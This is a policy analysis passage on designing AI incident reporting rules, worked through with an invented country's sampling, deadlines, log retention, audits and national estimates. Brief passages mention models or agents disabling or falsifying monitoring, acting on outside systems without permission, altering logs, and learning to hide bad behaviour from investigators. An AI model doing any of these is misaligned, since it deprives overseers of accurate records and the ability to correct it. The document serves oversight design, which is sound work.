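California's summary will be hard to interpret mainly because the law leaves so much unspecified. To produce usable figures, a rule would have to specify who reports, what counts as one incident, how soon and in how much detail companies must report, and how anyone can check that they have reported everything.

This section illustrates the choices with an invented country that has six frontier developers and 2,000 deployers in fields such as lending, hiring and medicine. These figures are assumptions, and so are the targets suggested below, because the published proposals contain almost no targets.

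### Who reports

All six developers should report, because no developer's figures can substitute for another's. The rule still has to define a frontier developer. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned, describes four kinds of threshold: the size of the company, the cost of training the model, the model's capabilities, and its impact, such as the number of users. The report recommends that legislators choose the one that fits the law's purpose.

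The number of users is the best criterion for counting harm, but nobody knows it until after release. A developer can estimate its training computation before training starts. The invented country could therefore cover any developer that passes either a computing threshold or a user threshold. The computing threshold would bring in powerful models that a company has so far used only internally, and the user threshold would bring in models that take little computation to train but become popular. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that computing thresholds can't account for AI agents. They would look at how autonomously a system acts, where a company deploys it and which tools it can use.

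There are too many deployers for a census, so the regulator would draw a random sample. If the coefficient of variation of their incident counts is 1.5, the formula for sampling sites gives 203 deployers for a standard error rate of 10%. If one in five doesn't respond, the regulator has to select 254 to get 203 responses.

Everyone other than developers could report voluntarily. Bommasani and colleagues recommend mandatory reporting for developers and voluntary reporting for users. Dixon and Frase's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024) proposes a third channel for the public, journalists and watchdog groups. Such reports could reveal new kinds of failure and gaps in the developers' reports, but the regulator should keep them out of its estimates because the people who send them are self-selected.

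Bommasani and colleagues suggest that developers could be exempt from mandatory reporting if they test their models sufficiently before release and publish a summary. This exemption would make the incident count less complete. If a developer with 45% of the country's AI use qualified, coverage by use would drop to 55%. Letting such developers file a simpler report instead would reward testing without losing the data.

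### What counts as one incident

If a faulty update makes a model recommend dangerous drug doses, and 400 people receive the advice through 12 companies' apps, a register could record one fault, 12 affected deployers or 400 affected people. Sidhu and colleagues leave the choice open, but a rule can avoid it by requiring all three counts. The fault would get one incident number, and the report would state how many deployers and people it affected. Sidhu and colleagues' reporting template has similar fields for the number of users and non-users affected, and the reporter marks each figure as known, estimated or unknown.

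The rule also has to specify when an incident ends. The template defines the end date as the day the system returned to normal functioning. If the same fault reappears after that date, it could count as a new incident. Otherwise a developer could keep one incident open for years and add each new failure to it.

Deployers will often report before anyone knows the cause. In the example, up to 12 companies might each report what looks like a separate problem, and the regulator would later link their reports to the developer's incident number.

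The regulator can scale up the sample's count of deployers' events to the whole country, but not its count of distinct faults. A fault that affects 200 of the 2,000 deployers will almost certainly appear in a sample of 203, while a fault that affects only one has a 10% chance. Multiplying the number of faults in the sample by ten would count the widespread ones ten times each. The regulator should publish the developers' faults and the deployers' events as separate figures, because adding them together would count some incidents twice.

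### Near misses and internal use

GovAI would make companies report near misses and internal incidents. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, would leave near misses to voluntary channels. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues that overly broad definitions produce so many reports that the important ones get lost. It adds that companies will interpret a vague definition differently, which makes their figures impossible to compare. Both points are sound, although the Forum has an interest in narrower requirements because its members would have to file the reports.

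Bommasani and colleagues would also start with a tightly defined set of harms and widen it after reviewing the reports. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) argue for a wider scope from the start, as long as the reports are short. They object to laws that make a company decide whether an event shows increased risk before it has to report, arguing that the purpose of the report is to find that out.

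A short list of observable events would answer most of these concerns. For example, a developer would have to report when:

- a copy of a model's weights leaves its control
- an agent acts on an outside system without its operator's permission
- a model or a person disables or falsifies the monitoring

This list would have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach and Anthropic to report the visa applications, without anyone having to estimate catastrophic risk. The list should also apply to internal use and testing. Arnold and Llerena point out that developers' internal models will usually be more capable than their public ones and may have fewer safeguards.

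The regulator should publish these events separately from harms, so that a developer that catches more escapes doesn't appear to be causing more harm.

### Nil returns and usage figures

Each developer and each sampled deployer should file a return every three months, even if it has no incidents. Suppose 150 of the 203 deployers report a total of 609 incidents in a year and the other 53 send nothing. If the 53 had no incidents, the average is three per deployer and the estimated national total is 6,000. If they failed to respond but are similar to the rest, the average is about 4.1 and the estimated total is 8,120. A tick box for "no incidents" would remove this uncertainty, except where deployers answer falsely.

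The same return should include usage. A developer could report the number of conversations and agent tasks its AI handled in the country, and a deployer could report the number of loans, job applications or scans. Developers should list internal test runs separately, because calculating the rate of escapes during testing requires the number of tests.

The rule could assign each conversation to the company that runs the model on its servers, so that it isn't counted three times. Bommasani and colleagues similarly suggest that companies hosting models regularly publish figures on downloads, queries or users, to help monitor the adoption of AI. Little of this information is public now. They cite a 2024 index of transparency among AI developers, in which disclosure about the effects of models after release scored lowest, averaging 15%.

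### Core fields

According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, New York asks for the same four items as California. These don't include the model's name or the number of people affected. Sidhu and colleagues' template marks 17 items as required, including the model's version, the type of harm and the suspected causes, but not the description of what the system did.

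A 2025 paper from CSET, the think tank at Georgetown University that also published Dixon and Frase's proposal, lists broader components. They include the type of incident, the severity of the harm, technical data, the people affected and the circumstances. The invented country could manage with ten core fields:

- incident number
- start date
- detection date
- model and version
- what the system did
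- where it was in use, including internal use
- type of harm
- number of people affected
- how the company learned of the incident
- suspected cause

Most of these are questions of fact, which may help the rule survive a legal challenge in the United States. Bommasani and colleagues note that courts are more likely to uphold a disclosure requirement if the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial" and the burden is not excessive.

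A rule could set a target of 95% for field completeness in final reports, and it should apply the target to each field separately. If every company left out the model and version but filled in the other nine fields, average completeness would still be 90%, and nobody could tell which model had failed.

The rule needs a separate limit on "unknown" answers, because a form with ten of them can still have no blank fields. Sidhu and colleagues' labels of known, estimated and unknown make these answers easy to count. For most fields, the country might accept "unknown" in up to 20% of final reports, with a higher limit for the suspected cause.

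### Deadlines and updates

A rule that sets a reporting deadline would have to specify when the time starts to run. New York's 72 hours begin when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, according to the governor's memo quoted in the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A company that notices a problem on 1 March and spends 30 days deciding whether it qualifies would have until 3 April. If the 72 hours began when an employee first had reason to suspect an incident, the deadline would be 4 March.

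An early deadline is reasonable only if the first report can be short. The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will send unreliable reports if a deadline assumes they have already found the root cause. Wei and Heim suggest an early report that the company can amend later, and Arnold and Llerena propose a simple notice when a full report would interfere with stopping the harm. The template from Sidhu and colleagues uses one incident number to link the initial, follow-up and final reports.

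The invented country could require companies to send a notice within 72 hours, a full report within 30 days, and updates every three months until they close the incident. Companies could report less serious events in their next quarterly return. They would also have to update a closed report if they learned that someone had died or that many more people were affected.

These deadlines don't make a company notice incidents sooner. Sidhu and colleagues suggest that companies set targets for their average detection time and face consequences, such as an external audit, for missing them. The start and detection dates in the core fields would let the regulator check whether companies meet their targets. A company could still improve its average by failing to detect the hardest cases, so the regulator should check case completeness alongside detection times.

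### Keeping the logs

GovAI recommends that the rules specify which data developers must preserve. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) identifies three kinds of information that investigators need: activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the agent's tools.

Suppose a shop's AI agent gives a customer wrong advice because it couldn't open the order history. From the conversation alone, the model would seem to have misunderstood the question. The tool's log would show the failed request, and a description of the agent's software might explain why the agent answered anyway.

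Developers have to keep the logs for longer than incidents take to come to light. If incidents surface as slowly as those in *Whose Risks Count?*, deleting logs after 90 days would destroy the evidence for more than half of them, while keeping logs for two years would preserve it for at least three-quarters.

Keeping every conversation for two years would be a serious intrusion on privacy. The country could instead require three levels of retention:

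| Data | How long |
|---|---|
| Time, model version, tools used and safety warnings for every session | Two years |
| Full content of ordinary conversations | 90 days |
| Full content of flagged sessions, a small random sample, and agents' actions on outside systems | Two years |

Once a company suspected an incident, it would have to keep everything related to the incident until the regulator closed the case. Sidhu and colleagues also recommend storing logs so that any unauthorised change is detectable, which matters when the agents may alter the logs.

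Under this compromise, if a chatbot's harmful advice triggers no warning and nobody complains for six months, the conversation will probably be gone unless the user kept a copy.

### Auditing case completeness

GovAI and CSET both recommend independent investigations of serious incidents. An investigation explains an incident the authorities already know about, so it can't show how many they have missed. The rule needs to require regular outside audits of randomly chosen records to show that.

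The rule should set the audit's size by the number of incidents found, not the number of records read. Suppose auditors visit 30 of the sampled deployers and find 300 reportable incidents, and the companies had reported 180 of them. Case completeness is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 54% to 66%. With only 100 incidents, the interval would run from about 50% to 70%.

Those intervals assume that each incident was reported independently of the others, but in practice some companies report nearly everything and others almost nothing. With ten incidents per company and a modest correlation of 0.1 between incidents at the same company, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1, or 1.9. The interval from the 300 incidents then widens to about 52–68%.

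The 60% figure for deployers gives no information about the developers, so each of the six developers needs its own audit. A developer with only a few incidents cannot supply 300, so its auditors could report the reason for each omission instead of a misleadingly exact percentage.

Auditors can't rely on an AI system's own account of what happened. Matias and Zhang warn that training can give models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that researchers have no reliable way to prevent this. Ezell and colleagues cite a study in which models learned to hide bad behaviour when developers penalised them for reasoning about it. An agent's written reasoning is still useful evidence, but auditors need to check it against records the agent couldn't edit. Human auditors can have a conflict of interest too, so the regulator should choose them even if the developer pays them.

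### From the reports to a published total

The deployers' reports and the audit can now produce an estimate for the whole country.

| Quantity | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Deployers in the country | 2,000 | Assumption |
| Coefficient of variation | 1.5 | Assumption; a pilot would have to measure it |
| Standard error rate before the audit | 10% | Policy choice |
| Deployers in the sample | 203 | Calculation |
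| Incidents they report in a year | 609 | Assumption |
| Reports expected if all 2,000 reported | 6,000 | Calculation: 609 × 2,000 / 203 |
| Incidents in the audit that companies had reported | 180 of 300 | Assumption |
| Estimated incidents | 10,000 | Calculation: 6,000 / 0.6 |

The estimate's error comes from the sample, which contributes 10%, and the audit, which contributes about 4.7% (the standard error of completeness, 2.8 points, divided by 60). The combined standard error is √(10² + 4.7²), or about 11%, so the 95% confidence interval is roughly 7,800 to 12,200. Allowing for clustering in the audit widens the interval only slightly, to about 7,700 to 12,300.

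If the regulator has money for improvements, it should first add deployers to the sample. Doubling the sample to 406 deployers would reduce the combined error to about 8%, while doubling the audit to 600 incidents would reduce it only to 10.5%. A larger audit would help more if completeness varied greatly between industries.

The regulator also has to repeat the audit. If completeness rose to 80% the next year and the true number of incidents stayed at 10,000, the scaled-up number of reports would rise from 6,000 to 8,000. Anyone still dividing by 0.6 would estimate about 13,300 incidents, an apparent increase of a third.

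The regulator could adapt the withholding rules used for US crime statistics to developers' reports. It would publish no national total if the developers that reported accounted for less than 80% of AI use, or if any developer with at least 10% of use failed to report. If the six developers had 45%, 25%, 15%, 8%, 5% and 2% of use and the two smallest failed to report, coverage would be 93% and the regulator could publish an estimate. If only the third-largest failed to report, coverage would be 85%, but the regulator would still withhold the total because that developer has more than 10% of use.

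Low case completeness is another reason to withhold an estimate. If companies had reported only 30 of the 300 incidents in the audit, completeness would be 10%, with an interval of about 6.6% to 13.4%. The regulator would have to multiply the count by a number between 7.5 and 15, and the combined standard error for the deployers would reach 20%. The country could withhold any total with an error above 20%.

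### How the published proposals compare

GovAI's seven recommendations cover near misses, internal incidents, independent investigations, ways to identify which company's agent was responsible, data preservation, legal protection for early reports, and plans to fix failures and share the lessons. The table compares them with the other proposals.

| Proposal | Who would report | Main contribution | Numerical target for coverage or completeness |
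|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI | AI developers | Near misses, internal use and preserved data | None among the seven recommendations |
| Dixon and Frase, and CSET's later paper | Companies by law; individuals, groups and the public voluntarily | One set of minimum data across government | None among the main recommendations |
| Bommasani and colleagues | Developers by law, users voluntarily | Narrow criteria first, with regular revision | None in the chapter on incident reporting |
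| Sidhu and colleagues | Developers, deployers, users and others | A reporting template and guidelines for monitoring | None |
| Matias and Zhang | Companies throughout the supply chain | Reporting on open models and agents | None among the main arguments |
| Frontier Model Forum | Companies that a precise rule covers | Separate channels for sharing and mandatory reports | None |

The proposals differ over near misses, but most call for clear definitions and standard information, and several would combine mandatory and voluntary channels. They contain much less about measuring whether the resulting data are complete. Targets for completeness depend on what the data are for, and Sidhu and colleagues list the purpose of incident reports as an unsolved problem.

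Dixon and Frase found that relying on voluntary reporting in healthcare led to missing incidents and to data that researchers couldn't compare. A common template would make the data easier to compare, but it wouldn't add the missing incidents.

### The burden and the flood of minor reports

Bommasani and colleagues argue that incident reporting costs companies less than many other kinds of regulation, because a company pays mainly when something goes wrong. Nil returns and usage figures would add a small regular cost.

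Sampling also reduces the time spent on reporting. NHTSA estimates that a car crash report takes two hours. At that rate, the 609 reports in the invented country would take about 1,200 hours, while a census of all 2,000 deployers would take 12,000. AI incidents may take longer to describe than crashes, but sampling would still save about 90% of the time.

Duplicate reporting rules can burden companies more than any single form does. Wei and Heim cite a count of at least 45 US federal requirements, from 22 agencies, for reporting cybersecurity incidents. They describe a better model, the US Coast Guard's National Response Center, which accepts reports on everything from chemical spills to railway accidents and forwards them to the right agency. AI companies could likewise report each incident once, through a portal that sends the report to every authority entitled to see it.

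The government's own costs may be higher. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that administering and reviewing mandatory cyber-incident reports in the United States will cost billions of dollars over ten years, but they expect the benefits to be far greater.

The concern about minor reports is strongest for near misses. If near misses were 300 times as common as harmful incidents, the highest estimate Wei and Heim cite, the invented country would have three million a year. Reading each for ten minutes would take 500,000 hours, or a year's work for nearly 280 full-time employees. Human reviewers therefore couldn't read every near miss, but they could read a short list of serious ones. For the rest, companies could keep their own logs and send the regulator a yearly total with a random sample.

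### Legal exposure

Companies are understandably reluctant to put their failures in writing. McGregor notes that in March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar lawsuits pending. Wei and Heim cite research suggesting that companies worried about lawsuits may deliberately keep fewer records. A reporting rule could therefore leave the regulator with less information than before.

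Legal protection can encourage reporting. In a survey of healthcare providers that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from use in lawsuits. The survey did not measure whether such protection increased actual reporting. GovAI recommends piloting such protection for AI companies that report early and candidly.

The protection should cover only the company's report, so that a victim's lawyers couldn't use the report as evidence but could still demand the underlying logs. Without that limit, a company could report a harmful failure mainly to keep the facts out of court. The protection should also apply only if the company reports accurately and on time, so that the company gains nothing by waiting to see whether a journalist finds out.

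McGregor suggests that governments begin with AI security incidents, since they already have established methods for collecting security data and the politics are easier. That may be the best way to start. But a count of security incidents would omit bad medical advice and unfair credit decisions, so governments would have to label it clearly, as McGregor also advises.

### Trade secrets and privacy

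A report about a model's failure could reveal how the model works. Bommasani and colleagues answer that a developer loses little by publishing what its competitors already know, and that it can give more sensitive information to the government alone if the government keeps it secure. Ezell and colleagues similarly separate what belongs in a report from what companies should keep for investigators who request it. A developer could therefore withhold its source code unless an investigation needed it.

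The rule should list the fields a company can't treat as confidential. For the invented country, these would include the date, the model and version, the type of harm and a short description. Without such a list, companies might redact the most useful parts, as some have done with crash reports. Companies could give exact usage figures to the regulator, which would publish them as broad ranges.

Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies anonymise and combine their reports. That would encourage frankness, but it would make an audit impossible if companies did it before submitting the reports to the regulator, because auditors have to match individual incidents to individual reports to calculate completeness. Instead, the regulator could remove the names and combine the figures before publishing them.

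Privacy is harder to protect, because a useful log may contain a user's health problems or an employee's messages. Sidhu and colleagues point out that attackers can sometimes identify people even in anonymised data. Auditors could reduce the risk by working on the company's systems and taking away only counts and short summaries. They would still have to read some private conversations, and a country that finds this unacceptable must accept less certainty about whether reports are complete.

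### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, pose the most serious difficulty. Their developers receive no logs from other people's computers and may never learn of an incident. Matias and Zhang therefore want reporting to cover the whole supply chain, including the companies that deploy such models. They cite a June 2026 University of Toronto demonstration that publicly available models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads.

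The sample of deployers would fill part of this gap. If 30% of the 2,000 deployers run downloaded models, about 61 of the 203 in the sample will too. Assuming the same coefficient of variation, the standard error for this group alone would be about 18%, low enough for a rough estimate. The regulator could sample more of these deployers to get a more precise estimate.

Hosting companies could supply some of the missing usage data. The number of queries run on a host's own servers is a reasonable measure of use. The number of downloads is a poor one, because a model downloaded once might serve a bank's million customers or might never be used.

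Neither the six developers nor the 2,000 deployers would report incidents in which a criminal runs a model at home. The regulator's estimate of 10,000 would not include these incidents, and the regulator would have to learn about them from banks, police forces and victims.
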